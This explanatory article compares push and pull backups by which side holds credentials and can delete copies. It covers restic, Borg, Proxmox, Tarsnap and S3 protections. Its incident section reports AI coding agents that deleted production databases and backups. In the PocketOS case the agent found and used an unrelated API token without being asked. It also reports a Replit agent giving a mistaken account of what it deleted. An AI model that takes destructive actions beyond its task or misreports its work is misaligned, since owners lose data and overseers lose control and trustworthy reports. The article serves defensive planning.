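# Push and pull backups: which side holds the credentials, and who can delete the copies

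## What do "push" and "pull" mean for a backup?

A backup is a copy of data, kept apart from the original, that an organisation can restore when a disk fails, a program corrupts files or somebody deletes the wrong thing. Most backups run over a network on a schedule, so one machine has to log in to another without a person typing a password. In a push backup, the machine with the live data logs in to the storage and writes a copy there. In a pull backup, the machine with the storage logs in to the live one and fetches the data.

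Both designs are common. Plakar's *Should you push or pull backups*, a guide from the makers of an open-source backup tool, treats the choice largely as a matter of convenience, with push suiting servers that different people run independently and pull suiting an organisation that wants to control many servers from one place. BackupAssist, which sells software for pulling, concedes that either design works "assuming no nefarious interference". The difference matters when somebody hostile or careless controls one of the two machines.

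### The vocabulary, with a shop as the example

Production means the live systems whose data needs a backup, along with the accounts that administer them. The backup store holds the copies. It can be a directory on a backup server, a repository (the structured folder where a backup tool keeps its data) or a storage bucket at a cloud provider. The backup system is the machine and software that run the store and, in a pull design, fetch the data. A credential is whatever a person or program presents to log in, such as a password, a private key or an API token (a secret string that a program sends instead of a password). Credentials work for anyone who has them, so an intruder who copies the key that a nightly job uses can log in wherever the job can.

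For example, a small online shop might keep its orders and customer records in a database on one production server. A separate backup server keeps 30 daily copies of the database.

Many backup tools call each such dated copy a snapshot, though Borg, a widely used open-source tool, calls it an archive. "Keep 30 daily copies" is the shop's retention policy, and pruning is the removal of whatever falls outside it. On the thirty-first night, the oldest copy is deleted. *Removing backup snapshots* describes the two commands used for pruning in restic, another open-source tool. One removes old snapshots from the list, and the other erases data that no remaining snapshot uses. Snapshots share unchanged data, so thirty of them usually need far less space than thirty full copies. Both commands require permission to read, write and delete in the store. Because disk space is limited, nearly every backup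 arrangement includes a person or job that routinely deletes old copies, and where that job runs affects which machine can delete the backups.

### Three meanings of "direction"

Data travels from production to the backup store in both push and pull backups. Different people may use the terms to describe which machine opens the network connection, which machine schedules the job, or which side holds rights on the other.

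The network connection is the easiest of these to see and the least informative. Bareos, an open-source backup system, divides the work among three programs: a Director that runs the jobs, a File Daemon on the machine with the data, and a Storage Daemon that writes the copies. According to Bareos' *Network setup*, the File Daemon normally connects to the Storage Daemon to send its data. An administrator can change one setting to make the Storage Daemon connect to the File Daemon instead. The data still flows into the store, and the Director still runs the job. Administrators usually make this change because a firewall blocks outgoing connections from production or because a client cannot look up the storage machine's name. An open connection carries traffic both ways, so an administrator needs to know which machine opens it to configure the firewall, but can infer very little from that about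 what either machine may do to the other's files.

Scheduling matters somewhat more. Plakar's guide defines a push model as one where each system starts its own backups, and a pull model as one where a central system starts them. An earlier version of the guide, *Push or pull backups*, gives an example with three servers and one backup host. For push, the administrator configures the tool on each server; for pull, the administrator configures it on the backup host and lists the three servers there as sources. Whoever controls the schedule can stop new copies, though this does not in itself delete existing ones. BackupAssist points out that scheduled jobs on production systems often go unmonitored, so an intruder can switch them off without anyone noticing.

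If production holds a credential that permits deletion in the backup store, anyone who controls production can delete the copies, regardless of which machine opens the connection or keeps the schedule. Otherwise, they have to obtain such a credential or break into the backup system.

Existing products mix the three freely, so the labels are inconsistent. Borg Backup Server's *Security architecture* describes a server that sets the schedule but has no login for the production machines. Small programs on those machines ask the server for work, then send their copies over connections they open themselves. The company calls this pushing, but the product's documentation calls it a "pull model" because the programs poll for work. BorgBackup's *Backing up in pull mode* defines the terms by which side initiates, so its "pull mode" includes a reversed connection through which the production machine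 still writes into the store.

In November 2011, a system administrator named Grant asked a Gentoo Linux mailing list whether push backups were fundamentally flawed. Florian Philipp replied that push versus pull was "just a secondary concern". His main technical question was whether the transfer protocol stopped the backup server from writing to the client, and the client from writing to older backups on the server.

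Push and pull therefore have to be defined by who holds the credentials if the definitions are to show who can delete the copies. In a push backup, production holds a credential for the backup store and writes copies into it. In a pull backup, the backup system holds a credential for production and reads the data from it. The direction of trust means which side holds rights on the other, and so which side can do harm if an intruder takes it over or its operator makes a mistake. Borg Backup Server is a push design with restricted rights under these definitions.

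Here is the simplest version of each design for the shop. The keys are SSH keys, the usual way for one server to log in to another unattended.

| | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Database server holds | A key to an account on the backup server that owns the shop's copies | No credential for the backup server |
| Backup server holds | No credential for the database server | A key to an account on the database server that can read the database |
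| Nightly backup and pruning run on | The database server | The backup server |

### Rights over the copies, one by one

"Access to the backups" covers at least six different rights, and a credential may grant only some of them. The table shows what each right allows and whether the shop's database server has it under each of the two simple designs.

| Right | What the holder can do | Database server under push | Database server under pull |
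|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Add tonight's copy | Yes | No |
| Read | Open old copies and restore from them | Yes | No |
| Overwrite | Replace the contents of an existing copy | Yes | No |
| Delete | Remove a copy | Yes | No |
| Change retention | Turn "keep 30" into "keep 1" | Yes | No |
| Administer the store | Add accounts, change permissions, erase the entire store | Only if the key belongs to an administrator's account | No |

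The backup server's own administrator has all six rights under either design, since the copies are on that machine's disks. The designs differ in what the backup server can do on production. Under push, it has no rights there. Pull protects the copies from production, but it makes production's security depend on the backup server, which can read the database. BackupAssist recommends a separate read-only login for this. Some pull arrangements need much more access. One of Borg's methods requires root access (the unrestricted administrator account on a Unix-like system), and Borg's developers warn that the backup server could then do "unlimited damage" to the machine it backs up.

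Some software lets an administrator grant the six rights separately. In Proxmox Backup Server, which backs up virtual machines and physical hosts, a client with the Datastore.Backup privilege can create copies but cannot delete or alter existing ones, according to Proxmox's *Backup Storage*. Other privileges cover reading other users' copies, deleting snapshots, modifying a store, creating or removing whole stores, and changing everybody's permissions. Ebner (2023) noted in *fix permission description*, a small correction to the Proxmox source code, that removing a scheduled pruning job requires the privilege to modify the store. Deleting a snapshot by hand requires a different privilege.

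A simple push does almost nothing to separate control of the backups from control of production. On an ordinary file server, an account that can write files can generally also replace and delete its own files. The retention policy offers no protection either when production runs the pruning, because anyone who controls the database server can change the "30" in the pruning command.

Grant's set-up shows that even a careful administrator can leave machines able to delete their own backups. Three machines pushed their data to one backup server using rdiff-backup. Grant gave each machine its own account, set the folders so that no machine could read or write another's copies, and restricted the SSH keys so that they could only run rdiff-backup. But rdiff-backup can also delete backups, so an intruder on one of the machines could use it to remove everything older than one second, erasing that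 machine's entire history. Grant had also considered copying the backups onward to another machine, but saw that the onward copy would repeat the deletion.

The BorgBackup FAQ describes the same exposure. In a simple push set-up, an attacker on the client could use Borg to delete all of that client's backups on the server. The FAQ suggests several remedies, including an append-only store, which accepts new copies and refuses deletions. The "yes" entries in the table therefore describe push in its plainest form, which is what an administrator gets by following only a quick-start guide.

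Under pull, production can't change or delete existing copies, but it still supplies the contents of the next one. If somebody empties the shop's database at noon, the backup server will fetch an empty database that night.

### Who counts as a production administrator

A production administrator is anyone or anything with full rights on production, such as an employee, an intruder with stolen credentials, or an AI agent. The threat model assumes that this administrator can use every credential stored on production or reachable from it, whether through malice, theft or mistake.

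This assumption is harsh but not far-fetched. Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, have an obvious reason to destroy the backups first. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, begins with the principle that a backup service should withstand attempts to destroy its data and protect that data from malicious editing, overwriting and deletion. People also destroy data by mistake. A BackupAssist developer who meant to work on a test system once deleted a table from the company's production server by typing the command in the wrong window. The table held sales leads that had cost the company over $50,000. The company's web host tried to recover them from backups and failed.

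A push job that runs at two in the morning needs a key that works with nobody present, so the key is stored on production, where an administrator can read any file or setting that the job can read. Encrypting the copies does not change this. Borg encrypts data on production before sending it, and BorgBackup states an attack model in which the client is trusted and the server is not. With a hostile production administrator, the client is the untrusted side. The encryption keeps a dishonest storage host from reading the shop's orders, but it does not affect whether someone at the database server can delete the copies.

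"Reachable from production" covers much more, and a pull design protects the copies only as long as the backup system's own credentials stay out of production's reach. Suppose the shop's one technician keeps the backup server's root password in a notes file on the database server, or uses a single cloud account for both machines. A production administrator then has all six rights, and every "no" in the table becomes a "yes". Production may also be able to use a key that isn't on its disk. SSH agent forwarding lets a remote machine use a key without receiving it, and Borg's developers caution that root on the remote machine can log in with any key loaded in the forwarded agent.

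An AI agent here means a language model connected to tools that let it run commands. Companies give such agents a shell (a command line on a server) or a cloud token so that they can install updates, fix faults and clear up unused resources. The operating system checks which account issued a command, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. An agent using an administrator's account can therefore do anything to the backup copies that the administrator can. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government security agencies from five countries say more generally that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk".

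Malice, theft and mistakes are risks with agents too. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. An intruder who compromises an agent can use its legitimate access in the same way. An agent may also interpret an instruction in a way nobody intended. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to cut the shop's storage bill might similarly delete backups because they are 30 copies of the same database. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) recounts a real case from April 2026, in which an AI coding agent deleted both the database and the backups of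 the startup PocketOS.

An agent that can only read the shop's sales reports has no more power over the copies than a clerk with the same login. In August 2026, commenting on an incident of unintended agent behaviour, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to avoid giving agents broad or unrestricted access and to keep a human reviewing what they do. It also listed an agent's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities among the things that raise the risk, so an agent may be able to reach more than its owner meant to allow. An agent with a root shell on the shop's database server doesn't need an exploit, because under the simple push design the backup key is a file on that server. The agent can use the key even if the person who set the task has forgotten it is there.

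## What have attackers and AI agents deleted with production credentials?

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database with a token the company had created for managing web domains. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its database ran on Railway, a cloud hosting provider. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and a Railway employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gave another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on how the deletion happened but disagree about the backups.

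### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

Crane published his account on Saturday 25 April and dated the deletion to the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, part of a public catalogue of AI failures, also gives 24 April. The events ran as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the service, when it hit a credential that didn't match.
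2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the disk space that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's API asked for no confirmation and carried out the request at once. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
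5. The volume held the production database. Railway kept each volume's backups in the volume itself, so by Crane's account the same request removed those as well.

The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, car-rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect vehicles. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

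Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that the data had been recovered, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. They connected about two days after the deletion, although Crane had tagged Cooper on the social network X within ten minutes of it. PocketOS therefore lost the use of its data for a weekend, and the three-month gap that made the story famous was temporary.

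Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. He doesn't specify which copies the team used. Whichever they were, neither PocketOS nor its agent could reach them with PocketOS's credentials.

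Crane also complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no way to limit what it can do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, for one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that Crane's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. But the narrower tokens differ in where they apply, and Abdelwahab describes none that could only manage domains. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the agent from deleting the production volume, but one limited to production presumably would not have.

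Both men had a stake in the dispute. Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's post also advertises Railway's own AI tools. Still, a change Railway made to its product supports part of Crane's complaint. Its dashboard had always given customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, while its API deleted volumes immediately. The API now waits 48 hours too, and the backups are kept for the same period before they are deleted. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time to undo it.

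### A course platform, a hobby project and a television series

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, another agent deleted a production database along with its snapshots. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes the night of 26 February 2026 in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). He managed his AWS account with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description and records what exists in a "state file". The same Terraform set-up managed the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The agent had advised him to keep the website and the platform separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

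Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. He then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent switched to the old file and ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes whatever the state file lists. That file listed the real course platform. Grigorev had seen the agent propose the command and allowed it, because using Terraform to remove resources it had created seemed sensible to him.

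The command deleted the database, the servers, the network and all the automated snapshots. AWS's event log still showed a backup from 2 a.m. that morning, but Grigorev could not open it. He upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that did not appear in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. As at Railway, the provider held a copy that the customer did not know about, but it would be risky to rely on another provider having one.

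Grigorev has since set up backups that Terraform does not manage. They include copies in S3, Amazon's file storage, which is set to keep earlier versions of deleted files. A nightly job restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also switched on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, though he points out that anyone with command-line access can switch it off. These measures should prevent a repeat of the accident, but they would do less against an intruder with full rights on the same AWS account.

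In the third case, the backups survived but were incomplete. A developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database on Supabase, a database hosting service, and let it repair the database's structure unattended. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to 28 July 2026. Antipov's report for a Russian security news site, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), retells the accident from the developer's Reddit post.

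The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Prisma's `prisma migrate diff` command compares two versions of that structure using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it can empty and rebuild. The agent supplied the address of the live database as the shadow. Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from outdated instructions. Those instructions didn't include the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those two tables disappeared entirely. The developer lost users, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries, but recovered part of the data from backups and reconstructed much of the rest from other sources. The harm was small because it was a personal project. A person approving the agent's commands one at a time could easily have let this one through, because "diff" normally means a harmless comparison.

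A better-known story, about a television series, probably did not involve an agent. Unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere, after a production company gave the agent access to the server that held it, according to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

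TV4 has an obvious interest in how the incident is reported, but its account is the only one from a named source. Because the backup failed, the editors would have lost the same months of work if an agent had deleted the season.

Agents can also mislead people about what they have deleted. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service for building apps with AI, wiped a user's database and then gave a mistaken account of what it had done. Fortune (2025) quotes the user as saying that he should have challenged it. PocketOS's agent wrote a long explanation when Crane asked for one, and admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model explaining an earlier action is generating new text, which may not describe what led to the action. The request log and the contents of the backup store are much better evidence, and anyone facing a deletion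 should check them before believing an agent that says the copies are gone.

### Ransomware gangs and "recovery denial"

At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agents deleted backups because they were attached to something else the agents were deleting. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, seek out backups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) uses the term "recovery denial" for destroying a victim's means of restoring its systems, so that the victim must either pay the ransom or rebuild. Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that is paid to investigate break-ins, bases its annual report on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

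Mandiant describes attackers who find where a company keeps its backups, retrieve the encryption settings, and then systematically delete backup objects from cloud storage and local machines. In on-premises systems, attackers have also disconnected the backup software from the virtual machines it protects, or encrypted the local copies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) names the operators of Akira and Qilin, both widespread ransomware families, among those who targeted backup systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud report highlights shift in ransomware tactics targeting backup systems* (2025), which covers a similar warning from Google a year earlier, lists three groups that deleted backup routines, corrupted stored data and changed users' permissions to prevent recovery.

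Attackers usually reach backups through accounts. Many companies keep all their logins in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and machines. If the backup server belongs to the same directory, anyone who becomes a directory administrator can log in to it too. Kutscher reports that attackers exploited badly configured certificate settings in Active Directory to create administrator accounts for themselves. Mandiant therefore advises companies to take their backup infrastructure out of the corporate directory and to keep copies of their most critical systems that are either offline or immutable, meaning they cannot be changed or deleted until a set date.

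Kutscher calls the change a "systemic shift" but gives no figure for the share of ransomware cases in which attackers reached the backups. Mandiant's clients are also an unusual group, since a company whose backups worked has less reason to hire investigators. Google also sells the kind of storage and security services recommended in the findings. The methods Mandiant describes are well attested because the accounts come from people who saw the damage, but it is harder to judge how common those methods are.

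Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the best-known large survey of ransomware victims, no longer reports how often attackers tried to destroy backups or how often they succeeded. For the survey, the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries between January and March 2026. All worked at organisations of 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit in the previous 12 months. Sophos sells firewalls, software that protects individual computers, and a monitoring service.

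Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks surveyed. Of the 1,214 organisations whose data was encrypted, 66% used backups to get data back, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom. These two figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the organisations did both. Some of those may have had incomplete backups, and others may have paid to stop the attackers from publishing stolen files, which backups can't prevent.

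The remaining 34% may include organisations that had no backups or found paying quicker, so it should not be read as the share whose backups were destroyed. Sophos attributes the rise to renewed investment in backups, which is plausible, but the survey did not test it. The rise does not contradict Mandiant, because gangs can try harder to delete backups in the same year that more companies put them out of reach.

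Respondents to Sophos' survey named compromised credentials as the root cause of 23% of attacks. Of the organisations attacked this way, 97% had some form of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Sophos suggests that many had not switched it on everywhere. Unattended backup jobs can hardly use it, because nobody is there to enter a code.

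### Which change would have saved the copies?

Three changes might have helped in each case: keeping a current copy in a separate store, using a credential without delete permission, and pulling backups instead of pushing them. The table shows the likely effect of each change on its own.

| Case | Current copy in a separate store | Credential without deletion rights | Pull design |
|---|---|---|---|
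| PocketOS | Saves the copy | Blocks the request, so the database survives as well | Saves the copy, because it sits elsewhere |
| DataTalks.Club | Saves the copy, if Terraform does not manage it | Blocks the command, so the database survives as well | Saves the copy, because it sits elsewhere |
| Supabase project | Helps only if more complete than the existing backups | Prevents the reset of the live database | Helps only if more complete than the existing backups |
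| *The Challenge Sverige* | Saves the edit, if the copy works | Unclear: TV4 has not said whose account deleted it | Saves the edit, if the job works |
| Ransomware cases | Helps if production's logins do not open the store | Stops deletion with that credential, but not with a stolen backup administrator's login | Removes the key from production, but fails if both sides share a directory |

The PocketOS case is strong evidence for keeping backups where the production account cannot reach them, but it does not show that pull is better than push, although it is often used to argue for pull. PocketOS was not pushing backups to a separate store. Its recent backups were in the same volume as the data they were meant to protect, so the agent could delete them without a credential for a backup store. If Crane's servers had pushed a copy to another provider every night, that copy would almost certainly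 have survived, even if the key used to push it had full deletion rights, because the agent was trying to delete a Railway volume and did not go looking for backups. A pulled copy would have survived for the same reason. The DataTalks.Club case supports the same conclusion.

Taking away deletion rights would have saved the live databases too. But somebody has to be able to delete a volume or change a table, and companies increasingly hand that work to agents. Grigorev no longer lets his agents execute Terraform commands, and he runs every destructive one himself. An owner who wants an agent to keep administering production needs backups that survive whatever the agent does there.

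Whether backups are pushed or pulled matters when someone deliberately looks for them. If the shop's database server holds a push key with full rights to the separate backup store, a gang that finds the key can delete the backups too. Pull leaves no such key on the server. A push key that can only add copies would also prevent the deletion, as long as the backup store enforces that limit. None of these cases compares restricted push with pull under the same attack, so the choice between them has to rest on what the backup tools permit.

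## Can a production system push backups without being able to delete them?

A production system can push backups without being able to delete them if the backup store rejects any request that would delete or replace an existing copy. Several widely used tools support this, but it is rarely the default, so an ordinary push gives production far more access than the nightly backup needs.

Suppose the shop uses restic, and its database server logs in to the backup server through an ordinary SSH account. The nightly job needs the SSH key and the repository's password, so both are on the database server. Anyone with root access there can run one command:

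`restic forget --keep-last 1 --prune`

This command keeps the newest of the shop's 30 copies and deletes the other 29, along with any data that only they used. If an intruder encrypts the database, runs the backup job and then runs this command, the shop's only remaining copy will be of the encrypted database.

restic has some safeguards against accidents. It ignores a policy of keeping zero snapshots, and since version 0.17.0 anyone who wants to remove every snapshot in one go has to add the option `--unsafe-allow-remove-all` and a filter such as the machine's name. These catch typing errors, but they are no obstacle to somebody who wants the copies gone. That person could also log in with the same key and delete the repository's files without using restic at all.

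Cloud storage has the same weakness. The restic developer fd0 (2018) pointed out that an attacker who breaks into a server that backs up to Backblaze's B2 cloud storage can copy the credentials and delete everything in the bucket.

### Overwriting destroys a copy too

Removing production's permission to delete backups does almost nothing to protect them if production can still overwrite them. Suppose a nightly job uploads a database dump, under a name such as `orders-2026-11-30.sql`, to a bucket that allows uploads but forbids deletions. An intruder on the production system can upload an empty file under the same name. Unless the bucket keeps old versions or blocks overwrites, the new file replaces the backup without any deletion request. The intruder can do the same to every other backup in the bucket.

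A store can prevent clients from overwriting backups by rejecting any upload whose name is already taken. The program rclone, which copies files to and from cloud storage, can also run as a server between restic and a bucket. One change to rclone's source code added an append-only option that makes this server return an error for deletion requests. A separate change makes the server reject attempts to overwrite existing files. With only the first change, a client could have replaced the whole repository with rubbish.

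Proxmox Backup Server cuts each backup into blocks and stores each block under a checksum of its contents, so altered data gets a new name instead of overwriting the original. Proxmox states that a compromised client "cannot corrupt or modify existing backups in any way".

The rule also has to cover encryption keys. The NCSC notes that an attacker doesn't need to delete an encrypted backup if they can delete or modify the key that decrypts it. restic keeps its key files, which the password unlocks, inside the repository. rclone's append-only rule protects them because it lets clients delete only lock files, which stop two jobs from interfering with each other.

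### Proxmox and the right to prune

Proxmox has separate privileges for creating and deleting copies. According to the manual for version 4.1.6 (Proxmox, 2026), Datastore.Backup lets a user create snapshots, and read and verify those they own. Datastore.Prune lets a user delete only snapshots they own.

Administrators assign privileges through built-in roles and cannot create custom ones. The DatastoreBackup role lets a system back up and restore copies it owns, and DatastorePowerUser also lets it prune them. A production system owns the copies it pushes, so the ownership rule doesn't stop it from deleting them. If the shop's database server has the DatastorePowerUser role, an intruder there can delete its entire backup history.

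The easiest set-up is even worse, because an administrator in a hurry could easily store the superuser's password on the production system. A new installation has only one user, `root@pam`, which has full rights, and the client program assumes that name unless given another.

Proxmox recommends a separate API token for each machine. New tokens have no permissions until an administrator grants some, and a token can never do more than the user it belongs to. In the manual's example, a user named John has full control of a store, but his token has the DatastoreBackup role and can only make backups and use its own copies. The shop should put only the token on the database server. If John's password is there too, an intruder can log in as John and get full control of the store. Proxmox's two-factor authentication would not stop this, since it covers only the web interface.

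In January 2026 a user asked on Proxmox's forum how to stop the root user of a production host from deleting its backups (Steffen, *How can I prevent root user in PVE to delete backups created*). A reply recommended giving each host its own token, limited to that host's namespace (a section of the store), with the permission "Datastore Access (hope that's the right one)". The manual's ransomware advice uses nearly the same phrase, but the manual lists no role with that name, and the role that fits is DatastoreBackup.

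Another forum thread, *User permissions for backup jobs, retention rules*, shows how the restriction gets undone. kriebz had correctly given a cluster the DatastoreBackup role, but the cluster's scheduled jobs also tried to prune after each backup. The backup server rejected the pruning, as it should, with an error naming the missing privileges, and old copies piled up well beyond the five that kriebz wanted to keep. kriebz responded by adding DatastorePowerUser, while suspecting that this was "a hack". That role would also let the cluster delete its own backups again. Proxmox advises leaving the client without deletion rights and scheduling the pruning on the backup server.

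### restic behind an append-only server

restic has no comparable set of roles. Its protection comes from a separate program, rest-server, which runs on the backup server and handles every request for the files. According to restic's *Rest Server*, the `--append-only` option allows new backups but prevents the deletion or modification of existing ones. Another option, `--private-repos`, confines each login to the repository that bears its name, so one hacked machine can't reach another's copies.

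Few of restic's other storage options have an append-only mode. An administrator can put rclone between restic and a cloud bucket, but rclone has to run on a machine that production doesn't control. Production then has a login for rclone but not the bucket's credentials. A user asked fd0 whether this made an append-only option unnecessary. It did not, because an attacker could still delete backups through rclone unless rclone rejected deletion requests.

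Clients in append-only mode can still remove lock files, since otherwise a crashed job would block every later one. *Locking + append-only mode*, a thread on restic's forum, discusses what a malicious client could do by removing locks repeatedly. If only append-only clients use the repository, the old data should be safe. But if a trusted machine prunes during a backup, it could erase leftover data that the new backup was about to reuse, which would damage the new copy. Older snapshots should survive, because pruning keeps the data they use.

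An append-only restic client can also read everything in its repository. An intruder on the shop's database server can therefore restore last month's copy and steal customer records that the shop has since deleted.

### Tarsnap's separate keys

Tarsnap, an online backup service for Unix-like systems, can take away reading as well as deletion. Its client encrypts the data and keeps a key file on the machine. The full key file contains separate keys for writing, reading and deleting archives, and Tarsnap's server checks that each request carries proof of the right one. A command called `tarsnap-keymgmt` produces a smaller key file with only the chosen rights:

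`tarsnap-keymgmt --outkeyfile write-only.key -w full.key`

The shop would leave `write-only.key` on the database server and move `full.key` somewhere safe. An intruder on the server could then add archives but could not read or delete the old ones. A key file that allows deleting individual archives also allows reading them, because Tarsnap has to read an archive to work out which data to remove.

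Under this arrangement, if the shop loses the full key, the backups are intact but nobody can restore them. If somebody makes the smaller file but forgets to remove the full key from the database server, an intruder can use the full key instead.

### Object versions and immutable copies

Amazon S3, the best-known object storage service, stores each file as an "object" in a bucket. It has separate permissions for uploading (`s3:PutObject`) and deleting (`s3:DeleteObject`). An upload can still overwrite an existing object, but with versioning on, S3 keeps the earlier contents as an older version. An ordinary deletion then only hides the object behind a marker, and permanently removing a version requires another permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`.

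A push credential for the shop would therefore allow uploading to a versioned bucket, and perhaps reading from it, but not removing versions. It must also not allow changes to the bucket's settings, because someone who can edit the lifecycle rules, which delete objects automatically after a set time, can make S3 delete older versions after a day.

Recovery can be tedious. If an intruder has overwritten thousands of files in a restic repository, administrators must work out when the attack began and restore each file to its version from before then.

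The remaining weakness of Grigorev's versioned backups is that an administrator of the account can delete them. S3's Object Lock addresses this by making each version immutable until a set date. In "governance" mode, users with a special permission can still remove the lock, but in "compliance" mode nobody, including the account's root user, can delete the version or shorten the period. The only way to delete the version early is to close the AWS account, which is a good reason to put the bucket in an account that production's administrators don't control.

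The drawback is that the shop can't delete backups it made by mistake. If somebody accidentally backs up a huge folder under a one-year compliance lock, the shop has to pay to store it for the full year.

Locks also work poorly with tools that share data between snapshots. Suppose the shop uploads its customer records in January under a 30-day lock and the records don't change. Because restic won't upload them again, a March snapshot still depends on the January files, whose lock ran out in February. Anyone with the right to delete those files can break the March snapshot, even though its newest files are still locked. To avoid this, the shop must either use software that keeps extending the locks on data still in use or regularly upload a complete copy to a new repository.

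### Borg's append-only mode, and its replacement

In Borg 1, which is still the production version, a client in append-only mode can successfully run `borg delete` or `borg prune`. The archives disappear from the list, but these commands do not erase their data.

In append-only mode, the data in a deleted archive survives because of how Borg 1 writes to a repository. Borg stores everything in a numbered series of segment files, and every command that changes the repository adds a transaction at the end. Deleting an archive adds markers that cancel the earlier entries, but the cancelled data stays on disk until somebody runs `borg compact`, which rewrites the files without it. Append-only mode blocks compaction. According to BorgBackup's *Additional Notes*, a client that tries to compact gets no warning or error, but nothing happens.

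An administrator can set Borg's append-only mode separately for each SSH key. On the backup server, production's key is restricted to the command `borg serve --append-only`, while a second key for maintenance runs `borg serve` with full rights. Production must have no other access to the server, because the mode doesn't restrict other programs, and an ordinary `rm` command would still delete the files.

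BorgBackup works through an example in which an attacker has deleted all the backups:

1. The repository's log lists transactions 1, 5, 11, 12 and 13, each with a time. A transaction's number is that of its last file, so transaction 11 covers files 6 to 11.
2. Security logs show that the attacker got in at 15:54:00. Transaction 11 has the time 15:54:23, so transaction 5 is the last one to trust.
3. The administrator copies the damaged repository, both to study the attack and in case the repair goes wrong.
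4. The administrator removes three index files, which Borg can rebuild, and then segment files 6 to 13.

This restores the repository to its state before the attack, but someone has to know when the attack began and be willing to delete files by hand inside the only surviving backup.

The repair also has a deadline. If an intruder on the shop's database server deletes every archive on Friday, and the backup server's own maintenance job prunes and compacts with full rights on Sunday, the Sunday job will permanently erase everything the intruder marked as deleted. According to BorgBackup's manual, such automated jobs make append-only mode "moot", and any write with full rights will remove the marked data. Compaction has been a separate command since version 1.2.0, but it is safest to treat the first write with full rights as the deadline.

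An attacker can also mark only a few pieces of an archive as deleted, so that the archive still appears in the list but won't restore properly. BorgBackup therefore recommends a full check of the data before each compaction.

In September 2018 a user noticed the problem with scheduled maintenance and asked Borg's mailing list whether append-only mode was worth using. Marian Beermann, who had contributed a lot to Borg before leaving the project, called the mode "a misfeature" in *questions about append-only mode repository* (2018). By Beermann's account, the developers added it because everyone assumed a proper solution was only a few months away. Using it correctly required detailed knowledge of Borg's internals. Anyone who wanted to delete old archives would also need extra tools to lock out untrusted clients during maintenance and compare the archives with what should be there.

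Borg's lead developer, Thomas Waldmann, was less negative. Replying in the same thread, Waldmann (2018) saw two safe ways to use the mode. An administrator could leave it on permanently and accept that the repository would keep growing, or could make sure that the existing backups were complete before deleting anything. He admitted that Borg offered little help with the second, but thought that "ranting" about the mode was not much use while nobody had anything better.

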